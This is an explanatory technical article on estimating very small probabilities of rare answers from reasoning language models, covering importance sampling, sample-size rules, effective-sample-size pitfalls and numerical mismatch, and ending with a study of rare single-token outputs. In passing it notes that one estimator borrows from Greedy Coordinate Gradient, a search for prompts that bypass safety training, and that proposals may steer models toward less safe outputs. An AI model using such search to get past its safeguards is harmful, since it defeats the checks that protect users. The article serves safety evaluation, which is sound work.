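# Estimating the probability of a rare answer by importance sampling over reasoning traces

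## The probability of an answer when the model reasons first

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before its final answer. For a maths problem, the trace may contain a derivation, a mistake and a correction; for a request that the model ought to refuse, it may contain some deliberation about whether to refuse. The model generates both the trace and the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually produce different traces, and sometimes different answers.

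A few dozen runs are enough to estimate the probability of an answer that turns up in half of all runs, but far too few for one that turns up once in 100,000. The useful methods for such rare answers come from rare-event simulation, the part of statistics that deals with estimating very small probabilities. The best known is importance sampling, which means drawing from a different distribution in which the event is common and correcting each draw with a weight.

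Some notation helps. Let c be the prompt, r a reasoning trace and a* the rare answer whose probability is in question. Let p be the target model, which here means the model together with the sampling settings it actually runs with. The probability of a single trace, p(r | c), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of the answer is then a sum over traces:

P(a* | c) = Σ_r p(r | c) · p(a* | c, r)

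Each term is the probability of writing the trace r times the probability of answering a* after it. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, call the sum the answer marginal. Nobody can compute it by listing the terms, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50,000 possible strings of 10,000 tokens.

Summing over traces can rank answers differently than comparing their single most probable traces. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, give a small example. Three traces lead to answer A, each with probability 0.2, and one trace leads to answer B with probability 0.4. The most probable single output ends in B, but A is the more probable answer, at 0.6 against 0.4. For a rare answer, the probability of any one output containing it is likewise only a lower bound on P, and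 usually too loose to be useful.

People want to estimate small values of P for at least two reasons. One is safety at scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may behave well in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If P is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs will produce no bad answers 99% of the time, while a billion such requests would produce about 10,000. They use each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces the behaviour in question, to forecast bad behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation used. For a reasoning model, this probability is a sum over traces.

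The other reason to estimate this probability is to guide search. Gideoni and Gal (2026), in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, define a useful discovery as an output with a high reward and a low probability of being generated. In their search method, a language model proposes batches of programs, and the next starting point is picked with a weight equal to a power of the reward divided by the program's probability. They want the probability of the program, not of the trace before it, because otherwise an ordinary program would look like a discovery just because unusual reasoning preceded it. On 300 competitive programming problems, the method solved about 30% with 50 programs per problem, while two standard evolutionary strategies needed about 100 programs per problem to solve as many. That result tests the whole search procedure, though, and provides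 little evidence about how accurate its probabilities are.

### Counting hits

The obvious estimator is direct sampling, also known as naive Monte Carlo: run the model n times, count the runs that end in a*, and divide by n. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is P(1 − P)/n. For a rare event the relative error (the standard deviation divided by P) matters more:

relative error = √((1 − P) / (nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP)

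The product nP is the expected number of hits, so the precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits rather than the number of runs. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits. When P is 1 in 100,000, that means about 10 million traces, or 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per trace, for one answer to one prompt. The assumed length is reasonable, since Wang and colleagues set a limit of 16,384 tokens for each trace and answer on competition mathematics.

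| P | Traces for 10% relative error | Tokens, at 10,000 per trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 10 trillion |

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *HyPER*, under the heading "rare-answer instability". HyPER is a method for getting better answers out of many parallel traces. It deals with unstable estimates by discarding rare answers and keeping only the few answers that the most traces support. This makes sense for finding the best answer, but it removes the data needed to estimate the probability of a rare one.

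The count is often zero. The chance of this in n runs is (1 − P)^n, which falls below 5% once nP exceeds about 3, so n runs without a hit give a 95% upper confidence bound on P of about 3/n. A thousand runs without a hit show only that P is probably below 0.3%. Even 100,000 runs without a hit are compatible with a P of 1 in 100,000, since a probability of that size produces no hits in 37% of such experiments.

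### Scoring the answer instead of drawing it

Direct sampling draws a trace at random and then draws an answer at random. The second draw is unnecessary if the model's token probabilities are available. After sampling a trace r, one can append a* to it, run the model over the combined text and multiply the probabilities it gives to the tokens of a*. The result is p(a* | c, r), or s(r) for short. The average of s(r) over n sampled traces is also an unbiased estimate of P, and it can be above zero even when sampling an answer after each trace never produces a*.

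Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this substitution for training. Their method, VeriFree, rewards a trace with the probability it gives to the reference answer, where the usual approach draws an answer and marks it right or wrong. They prove that the variance of their training gradient is never higher as a result. The argument for P itself is short. Let X be 1 if a run ends in a* and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance splits the variance of X into a part that arises after the trace and a part that arises between traces:

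Var(X) = E[s(r)(1 − s(r))] + Var(s(r))

The variance of direct sampling includes both terms. Averaging s(r) removes the first term, which cannot be negative, so the averaged estimator never has higher variance for the same number of traces. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) relies on the same guarantee for its estimator of KL divergence.

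The size of the improvement depends on how much the probability of a* varies between traces. Take P = 1 in 100,000 again, and suppose that a fraction f of traces give a* the same nonzero probability and the rest give it zero. The averaged estimator then needs about 100/f traces for a 10% relative error.

- If every trace gives a* a probability of 1 in 100,000, then f = 1, the variance is zero, and a single trace is enough.
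- If one trace in 1,000 gives it a probability of 1%, the estimator needs about 100,000 traces, a hundredth of what counting needs.
- If one trace in 100,000 makes a* certain and the rest exclude it, the estimator needs 10 million traces, and the gain is nil.

So the number of samples needed depends on how rare the relevant traces are, however rare the answer is. Reasoning models are probably near the bottom of this list much of the time. A trace that works through a problem tends to end by stating its result, which the model then copies into the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. The probability of "6" is small after that conclusion and close to one after a trace that concludes 6. When s(r) is nearly always close to 0 or 1, the term that averaging removes is nearly zero.

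The estimate can look precise even when it is far too low. Suppose all n sampled traces give a* a probability of around one in a trillion. The average and spread of these probabilities are tiny, but a rare kind of trace that the sample missed could still make a* certain, and that kind may account for nearly all of P. The safe upper bound on P is therefore still about 3/n, the same as for a count of zero.

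Marginal sharpening, the method of Arzhantsev and colleagues, averages over traces to sample answers in proportion to the answer marginal raised to a power K, which favours answers that many traces support. When K is a whole number, the K-th power of the marginal exactly equals the product of the answer's probabilities under K independently drawn traces, averaged over draws of those traces. Sampling exactly from this distribution would require a sum over all possible continuations, so the method builds one shared answer token by token. It favours tokens that are likely under several traces and gives more weight to groups of traces that have agreed with the answer so far. With 32 traces and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it solved 34 to 35% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest tasks, against 31% for majority voting over 32 outputs. On the MATH-500 problem set,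 majority voting did slightly better, at 93.2% against 92.4 to 92.8%. Arzhantsev and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the answers. Two correct programs rarely match character for character, so a vote over strings splits their support, whereas mathematical answers are short and easy to compare.

Wang and colleagues apply the averaged estimator more literally. They generate 16 traces, draw 32 candidate answers from them, score every complete candidate under all 16 traces, and average each candidate's scores. In one test on competition mathematics, they sharpened only the averaged answer probabilities and left the distribution of traces unchanged, which raised the chance of selecting a correct answer from 66.5% to 76.9%. So the averages are informative about common answers.

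The same procedure would be misleading for rare answers, because the trace that produced a candidate is also one of the 16 that score it. If an answer with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 turned up after a trace that made it certain, it would score at least 1/16 with equally weighted traces. The problem is worse for Gideoni and Gal, who approximate the program's probability from a single trace, the one that led to the program. This estimate of P is too high on average. The bias matters less in their search, which only divides by the estimate, because the reciprocal is right on average as long as every trace gives the program some probability. But the reciprocals can vary enormously. Estimating P without this bias requires traces drawn without regard to how they ended.

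### Sampling traces from another distribution

If the traces that matter are rare under the target model, the remedy is to draw traces from somewhere else. Call the new distribution the proposal, q. It could be the same model at a higher temperature, a modified copy or a different model altogether. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(r) changes nothing:

P = Σ_r q(r) · [p(r | c) / q(r)] · s(r)

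The right-hand side is an average over traces from the proposal q. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(r). The estimator draws n traces from q and averages w(r) · s(r) over them. It is unbiased as long as q gives some probability to every trace that contributes to P.

In the worst case from the list above, one trace in 100,000 makes a* certain. Suppose we sample from a proposal that produces such traces half the time, without changing their frequencies relative to each other. Each one gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Half of the draws contribute 0.00002 and the other half contribute zero, so the average is 0.00001, the correct probability. Reaching a 10% relative error now takes about 100 traces instead of 10 million.

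The example understates the difficulty by giving every useful trace the same weight. In practice, each weight is a product of one ratio per token, and such products spread out quickly as traces get longer. Qiu and colleagues use the same identity for HyPER, treating everything their system does to the sampling (temperature, pruning, branching) as the proposal. They note that the ratio is generally intractable for such a pipeline and replace it with a score based on each trace's length and the model's confidence in it. This score can help choose between leading answers, but a count weighted by it no longer estimates P.

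Which proposal would be best? The variance of the estimator is

(1/n) · (Σ_r p(r | c)² s(r)² / q(r) − P²)

and it is smallest when q(r) is proportional to p(r | c) · s(r). Dividing by P, so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

q*(r) = p(r | c) · s(r) / P

By Bayes' rule, this is the trace posterior, the target model's distribution over traces given that they end in a*. The same formula appears in *RAVR* (2025), a paper on training models with reference answers. If traces are sampled from this posterior, w(r) · s(r) = P for every trace r, so the estimator has zero variance and a single trace is enough to compute P.

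Nobody can sample from the trace posterior directly. Its formula contains P, the quantity to be estimated. One could run the target model and keep only the traces that end in a*, but each kept trace would take 100,000 runs on average, which is direct sampling again. Generating the trace token by token doesn't avoid the difficulty. To follow the trace posterior, one would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token by the chance that the trace, continued by the target model from there, ends in a*. That chance is the prefix value of the partial trace, and computing it is the original problem from a later starting point. The trace posterior does provide a standard for proposals. A good proposal produces the traces that the target model would produce when it gives the answer a*, in roughly the same proportions.

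### What counts as the answer

All of this assumes a precise definition of the event "the answer is a*". When the probability is small, the choice of definition can change the result by orders of magnitude.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the same answer can be written as 8/5, 1.6 or a fraction in LaTeX, but their proof assumes a single correct string and exact matching. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) repeats this condition when it describes the method, and adds that the probability of a long reference answer can vanish. *RLPR* (2025), which also rewards traces by answer probability, reports that the likelihood of the full string is overly sensitive to small changes such as synonyms. It therefore averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. The average may well be a better training signal, but it is not the probability of any event, so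 it cannot replace s(r).

If an answer has only a handful of spellings, one can score each of them and add up the results. Each string should include the token that ends the answer, or "1.6" would also cover "1.65". An answer such as "usable instructions for making a poison" has too many possible wordings to list, so one has to draw answers and have a checker judge them, which brings back some of the variance that scoring removed. Drawing m answers from each trace divides the E[s(r)(1 − s(r))] term by m, and short answers take little compute compared with a long trace. The checker has to be very accurate, because if P is 1 in 100,000 and the checker wrongly flags one output in 10,000, there will be about ten false hits for every true one.

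The characters around the boundary between trace and answer can merge into different tokens depending on what follows. An answer pasted in after the trace may then begin with a token sequence that the model would hardly ever produce. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the trace just before the last character of the opening answer tag, where the token split is always the same.

Some traces never reach an answer. In the experiments of Arzhantsev and colleagues, increasing the output limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 28.5% to 84.5% under ordinary sampling. The limit is therefore part of the target model. Wang and colleagues deal with overlong traces by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, and on everything except code they start the answer with a fixed opening for a boxed result. Both are reasonable ways to get an answer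 from every trace, but they change p, so the measured probability describes the model with those interventions in place.

Sampling settings matter at least as much. Temperature rescales the token probabilities before each draw. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 at temperature 1, the rarer one's probability drops to about one in a trillion at temperature 0.25. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%, at each step. A trace that depends on a discarded token has a probability of exactly zero. If the deployed model runs with top-p, those zeros belong in P. If only the proposal uses it, they break the condition for an unbiased estimate, which then omits every trace that needs a discarded token, without any warning. Wang and colleagues compare against a particle sampler named Power-SMC,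 whose proposal uses a temperature of 0.25 and a top-p of 0.9 in most settings. Those choices do little harm when the goal is a good answer, but they could make an estimate miss most of a rare answer's probability.

### What access each estimator needs

The estimators differ in how much of the model they need to see, and it is useful to separate three levels of access.

A user who can only send prompts and read outputs can use direct sampling and the 3/n bound. They can't compute importance weights, because they can't see how probable each trace was.

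**Token probabilities.** The user can also obtain the probability that the target model gives to each token of a text. This allows the averaged estimator and importance sampling from any proposal whose own token probabilities are known. The interface has to score text that the user supplies, as well as text the model has just written, because the estimators must score a* after traces that ended in other answers and must score traces that another model wrote. Gideoni and Gal list this requirement as a limitation of their method, because not all closed models return log-probabilities. Some also hide the trace, and the weights can't be computed without it.

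**Internals.** The user has access to the model's weights and activations. The formulas stay the same, but the user has many more ways to make a proposal. They can add a fixed vector to the activations to make a behaviour more likely (activation steering), or fine-tune a copy of the model to write the traces that contribute most to the answer's probability. The altered model still generates one token at a time with known probabilities, so the importance weight of each trace can be computed as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

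## How trace length limits reweighting: a worked example

A steered or fine-tuned model usually gives every token a slightly different probability than the target model does, including tokens that have no bearing on the rare answer. Over 10,000 tokens, even tiny differences can make the importance weights useless. P and the trace length determine how close the proposal must be to the target model.

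The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it compares the trace posterior q*, which is the ideal proposal, with the actual proposal q:

KL(q* || q) = Σ_r q*(r) · ln(q*(r) / q(r))

This is the log-ratio of the two distributions, averaged over traces drawn from the trace posterior. It is measured in nats, where one nat corresponds to a factor of e, or about 2.7.

### How many samples are enough

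Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under a condition explained below, the estimate becomes accurate at a sample size of roughly exp(KL(q* || q)) and is usually inaccurate well below it. Dividing the importance sampling estimate by P shows why. Each term becomes w(r) · s(r) / P, which equals q*(r)/q(r), so the relative estimate is the average of this ratio over the sampled traces. If the ratio is about 1,000 for the traces that make up most of P, the proposal produces them a thousandth as often as the trace posterior would, and a sample of 100 will probably contain none of them. The estimate is then far too low, even though its average over all possible samples is exactly P.

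Their theorem for rare events is more precise. With exp(KL + t) samples, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 · √(Pr[ln(q*(r)/q(r)) > KL + t/2])

where the probability is over traces from the trace posterior. A matching inequality shows that with exp(KL − t) samples the estimate will probably fall short of P. Both results depend on the same condition: for most traces in the posterior, the log-ratio has to be close to its average.

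That is plausible when the mismatch consists of many small, roughly independent differences. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to a trace of 100 coin flips, where the probability of heads is 0.7 under the distribution of interest and 0.5 under the proposal. Their formula gives a KL divergence of 8.2 nats, and the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats. The required sample size is therefore about 3,700, give or take a factor of about 50. A calculation based on the variance would give about 2.8 million. The divergence grows in proportion to the trace's length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so the condition is easier to meet for longer traces.

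The rule gives only an order of magnitude. For direct sampling, the bound above guarantees an average relative error of 10% only with about 10,000/P runs, although fewer than 100/P are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight.

### A budget of 11.5 nats

Suppose we use the target model as its own proposal. Every run that ends in a* then has a ratio of 1/P, so the KL divergence is ln(1/P) and the rule gives 1/P samples. This is the familiar cost of direct sampling, as Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) also derive in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Any other proposal has to beat it. (Scoring the answer instead of drawing it reduces the divergence if traces leave the answer open. The figures here assume that each trace settles its answer.)

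For P = 1 in 100,000, ln(1/P) is 11.5 nats, so by the KL rule a proposal further than this from the trace posterior is worse than direct sampling. The divergence of a whole trace is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over traces from the posterior. For a 10,000-token trace, the break-even point is therefore an average of 0.00115 nats per token. The figures in this example are illustrations calculated from the rule, not measurements on a model.

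This budget is very small. If every token were a fair coin flip under the trace posterior, the proposal's probabilities could be off by at most about 2.4 percentage points per token. Or the proposal could match the posterior exactly except at ten tokens, where it gave the required token about a third of its posterior probability.

Now take a proposal that is off by 0.002 nats per token. On a short output this is harmless, but on a long trace it is fatal:

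| Trace length (tokens) | Total mismatch (nats) | Samples needed, by the KL rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | about 7 |
| 5,760 | 11.5 | 100,000 (same as direct sampling) |
| 10,000 | 20 | 485 million |
| 20,000 | 40 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

At 10,000 tokens, this proposal needs nearly 5,000 times as many samples as direct sampling. An estimator that works well on 100-token answers may therefore fail on reasoning traces, even if the proposal is just as good at each token.

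It may seem odd that a proposal that often produces the rare answer can do worse than a model that almost never does. An identity from one of Beh and colleagues' proofs explains it:

KL(q* || q) = ln(1/h) + KL(q* || q_hit)

Here h is the proposal's hit rate, the share of its traces that end in a*, and q_hit is the distribution of those traces. For the target model, the first term is 11.5 nats and the second is zero, because its rare hits are exact draws from the trace posterior. A proposal that hits half the time reduces the first term to 0.7 nats, but it improves on the target model only if the second term is below 10.8 nats. A high hit rate is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the proposal's hits must also resemble the target model's hits, down to the wording.

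In a real trace, the mismatch would be uneven. Any reasonable proposal agrees almost perfectly with the model when the model copies a formula or finishes a common word, so most of the divergence probably comes from a minority of uncertain tokens. This makes the budget easier to meet than the per-token average suggests, but the total is unchanged, and longer traces usually contain more uncertain tokens.

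### A precise estimate that is three times too low

The KL rule fails when the log-ratio is not close to its average. A toy example with three kinds of trace shows how wrong the estimate can then be. Nearly all of the target model's traces are of kind A, which almost never gives a*. Kinds B and C are two rare routes to a*. For example, B traces might contain an arithmetic slip and C traces a misreading of the question. Whoever built the proposal knew about B but not C.

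| Kind | Probability under target | s, the probability of a* | Share of P | Probability under proposal | w · s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99995 | 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | about 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 31% | about 0.5 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 4 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 69% | 1 in a million | 20 |

The true P is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and more than two thirds of it comes from C. A sample of 1,000 traces from the proposal has a 99.9% chance of containing no C trace. In that case, the estimate will be about 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of about three. Its standard error will be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, so it will look precise to within 3% even though the true value is about 70 standard errors away.

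The estimator is still unbiased. About one experiment in 1,000 includes a C trace, which adds 20/1,000, or 0.02, to the estimate and makes it nearly 700 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the common underestimates. A researcher who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get an underestimate and see no sign that it is wrong.

The KL divergence in this example is 9.1 nats, so the rule suggests about 8,700 samples, but a sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of containing a C trace. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, which are 13.4 nats for C and negative for A and B, so no trace has the average value. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that avoids this problem. For a sequence of increasingly hard problems, they prove that the relative estimate converges to 1 if and only if the sample size outgrows the ratio q*/q itself for almost all traces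 from the posterior. This ratio is about 687,000 for C traces.

Reaching a 10% relative error takes about 47 million traces with this proposal, but about 2.1 million when averaging s(r) over traces from the target model. Choosing between the two by the KL rule would still lead to this less efficient proposal, because the target model has the larger KL divergence from the trace posterior, at 9.9 nats.

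### Why effective sample size misses the problem

A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted samples that the weighted sample is worth. With u = w · s for each sampled trace, the formula is

ESS = (Σ u)² / Σ u²

The ESS is n when all the terms are equal and close to 1 when one term dominates. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply the same formula to the importance weights in a sampler for climate models. They note that without resampling, ESS/n approaches 1/(1 + χ²) as n grows, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of mismatch that is very sensitive to large ratios.

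In the toy example, this limit is about two in a million, so 1,000 traces are equivalent to about 0.002 of a perfect sample. But in 99.9% of experiments, the ESS computed from the sample will be about 510. The formula includes only traces that the proposal produced, and in those experiments it produced none of the traces that would have lowered the ESS.

Some people compute the ESS from the weights w alone, without the factor s, which is even less informative here. The result is about 500 in a typical experiment and still about 300 when a C trace turns up. This version measures how closely the proposal matches the target model, which produces almost entirely A traces, but the relevant comparison is with the trace posterior.

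The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will very probably fall below it by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. The guaranteed sample size is astronomically large, so they present this as a conceptual result. They propose instead to average the largest single weight's share of the total over repeated experiments, and to treat the sample as large enough if that average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the toy example, the average for the terms u is about 0.002, which passes the check.

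Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample with much the same structure. The proposal is uniform over N points, and the target puts slightly more than half its probability on one of them. Until the sample includes that point, every weight is equal and there is no sign of a problem. The statistics blogger Xi'an, in *importance sampling with infinite variance*, tried the check on another example and found that it can look fine just before the estimate jumps. He adds that the ESS has the same problem.

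No check based only on those 1,000 traces could solve this. For a second target model that is identical except that its C traces never give a*, the true P is 9.1 × 10⁻⁶. In 99.9% of experiments the sample contains no C trace, so the data cannot distinguish the two models. Distinguishing them then requires information from another source, such as a different proposal or a guaranteed limit on the weights.

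### Mixing in the target model

One way to limit the weights is to mix the target model into the proposal. The effect depends heavily on whether the mixing happens at each token or once per trace.

One option in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is per-token mixing, which draws each token from the target model with probability α and from an altered, less safe model with probability 1 − α. The paper points out that any α above zero keeps the KL divergence from the target model to the mixture finite, but this is a weak guarantee for a long trace. The mixture gives each token at least α times its target probability, so the ratio of target to mixture probability is at most 1/α per token, and the weight of a trace with T tokens is at most (1/α)^T. With α = 0.5 and 10,000 tokens, the limit is about 10^3,010. Lowering it to 100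 would require an α of about 0.9995, which leaves the altered model little influence on the trace.

Actual weights will usually be far below this limit, since the two models assign similar probabilities to most tokens. But occasional large differences can still make a weight very large. If the altered model gives almost zero probability to 30 of the tokens in a C trace, mixing with α = 0.5 multiplies the weight by about two at each of them, and the weight reaches about a billion.

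The alternative is to choose the model once, before the trace begins, and let it write the whole trace. The probability of a trace is then

q_mix(r) = α · p(r | c) + (1 − α) · q(r)

and the weight p(r | c)/q_mix(r) can never exceed 1/α, whatever the length. The estimator has to use q_mix in the denominator for every trace, so both models must score each trace regardless of which one wrote it. In return, the mixture never needs more than about 1/α times as many traces as averaging s(r) under the target model. In terms of the KL budget, mixing per trace with α = 0.5 adds at most 0.7 nats to the target model's own divergence. Mixing per token could add up to 0.7 nats for each token.

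In the toy example, per-trace mixing with α = 0.5 reduces the weight of a C trace from 40 to just under 2, and the number of traces needed for a 10% error from 47 million to 2.3 million. Sampling from the target model alone takes roughly as many. The mixture therefore avoids the large increase in traces but provides no speed-up, because it still doesn't find C any faster than the target model does. About 98% of experiments with 1,000 traces would still miss C and give an estimate of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶.

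The mixture does provide an upper bound on the contribution of unseen traces. If a kind of trace specified in advance never appears in n draws, the 3/n bound applies to its probability under the mixture, so it contributes at most 3/(αn) to P. For 1,000 draws and α = 0.5, this is 0.006, hundreds of times the estimate. Reporting this bound alongside the estimate gives a much fairer picture than the standard error does.

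To do better, the proposal has to cover C. If it produced each of the three kinds a third of the time, about 70 traces would be enough for a 10% error, compared with 47 million for the original proposal. Designing such a proposal requires knowing that C exists. Mixing several proposals built in different ways makes it more likely that at least one covers C, and here too the sampler should choose among them once per trace. Other methods limit how far the weights can spread, either by steering only the first tokens or by splitting, which copies promising partial traces and drops others.

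### When the software disagrees about the probabilities

So far the weights have been exact. In practice, the program that generates a trace and the program that scores it may compute different token probabilities from the same model. This problem is familiar in reinforcement learning, where researchers typically generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with a separate training engine. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences to numerical precision, the low-level routines (kernels) that each engine uses, and the order in which the engines add numbers.

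The order matters because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Changing the number of texts a GPU processes at once can change the order, as *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains. The same paper compares the log-probabilities from two engines while training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The average difference is small, but for a few tokens it is close to 1 nat.

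Small differences add up over a trace. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 32 responses to each of several competition maths questions, at temperature 1 and without top-p, then scored the same tokens with the same model weights in a training engine. The target model was in effect its own proposal, so every importance weight should have been exactly 1. In BF16, the number format that most language models use, the importance weights drifted away from 1, and the drift grew with response length. In FP16, the drift was about 24 times smaller. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16.

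*Relax* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning system, reports that the two engines' log-probabilities for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model differ by an absolute value of 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. If the errors at different tokens are independent, their sum grows with the square root of the trace length. As a rough estimate, the sum over 10,000 tokens is about 1.2 nats in BF16, so a typical weight is off by a factor of more than three. In FP16 it is 0.16 nats, a factor of about 1.2. If the errors all had the same sign, the BF16 total would be 122 nats.

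The independent case is more plausible, and its effect on the estimate depends on which probabilities go into the weight. If the denominator is the probability that the inference engine actually used when it drew each token, the estimate is still right on average for the target model as the scoring engine computes it. But the extra noise means that BF16 needs about four times as many traces at 10,000 tokens and nearly 90 times as many at 30,000, assuming the errors in the log weight are roughly normal. If someone instead recomputes the denominator in the scoring engine, the traces no longer come from the distribution that the formula assumes, and collecting more of them won't remove the resulting bias.

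A single token can also account for most of the change in a sequence's weight. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes sequences in which one token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens differed by around 0.001. That one token changes the weight by a factor of about 40. These sequences come from training runs that were going wrong, so they show how large the mismatch can get rather than its typical size.

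Some of the usual fixes from reinforcement learning don't work for estimating P. One kind corrects each token separately. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that this does not reweight the text before the token, whereas an estimate of P needs the product of the corrections over the whole trace. Other methods cap large weights, which makes training more stable but removes contributions that a rare-event estimate depends on. Qi and colleagues use a cap of 3 in their experiments. In the toy example, that cap would reduce the weight of a C trace from 40 to 3, and the estimate would settle at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ however many traces one drew.

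Eliminating the mismatch is safer. One option is to use FP16, which Qi and colleagues found ran as fast as BF16, whereas 32-bit inference was nearly three times slower. Engineers can also force both programs to perform the same operations in the same order. In *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the vLLM and TorchTitan teams demonstrate bit-for-bit agreement between sampler and trainer on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* extends such agreement to models split across different numbers of GPUs. Fixing the order of operations usually slows the programs. To check whether the slowdown is worthwhile, engineers can generate some traces with the target model, score them with the same software that will compute the weights, and see how far the weights are from 1.

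## Rare single-token outputs: the Alignment Research Center's study

Measuring an estimator's error requires a test case with a known true probability. Wu and Hilton (2024) built such a test for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and compared four estimators on it. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, and call the problem low probability estimation. Their models have at most four layers and write no reasoning, but the problem has the same form as for a reasoning model. Two of the four estimators can give a positive estimate without ever producing the rare output.

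### The test

The task is to estimate how often a model M outputs a target token t when its input x comes from a known distribution p:

P = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from p

The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, the raw score it gives each token before converting the scores into probabilities. The input therefore determines the output and is the only source of randomness.

The three models have one, two and four layers, with internal vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Python tokens ending in a colon, English words in random order, and "He screamed:" followed by random capitals and punctuation. In all eight, each token is independent of the others, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

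To get the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimator was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) forward passes, or runs of the model over an input. With direct sampling, even a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear only 0.66 times on average in that many runs.

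### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the estimators use importance sampling on the inputs. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token at each position separately:

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T)

The score s_i(x_i) estimates how much the target's logit would rise if token x_i stood at position i. It comes from the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, averaged over inputs from q. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores change the distribution. Each sampled input gets the usual weight p(x)/q(x).

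This approach misses interactions between tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, for example, no single token has a high score on average. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input by its target logit M_t(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T)

The method can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

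### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two estimators fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculate what fraction of that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simple baseline. For each sampled input, it records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It then fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero. The result is very sensitive to the fitted mean and standard deviation. If the mean is −20 and the standard deviation is 4, the estimate is about 3 in 10 million. Raising the standard deviation to 4.4 makes the estimate nearly ten times larger.

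Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activation vector just before the model converts it into logits. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs, record the vectors, and whiten them, which means rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t, and take its direction as d.
3. Split each recorded vector into a part a along d and a remainder b.
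4. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations for which t has the highest logit.

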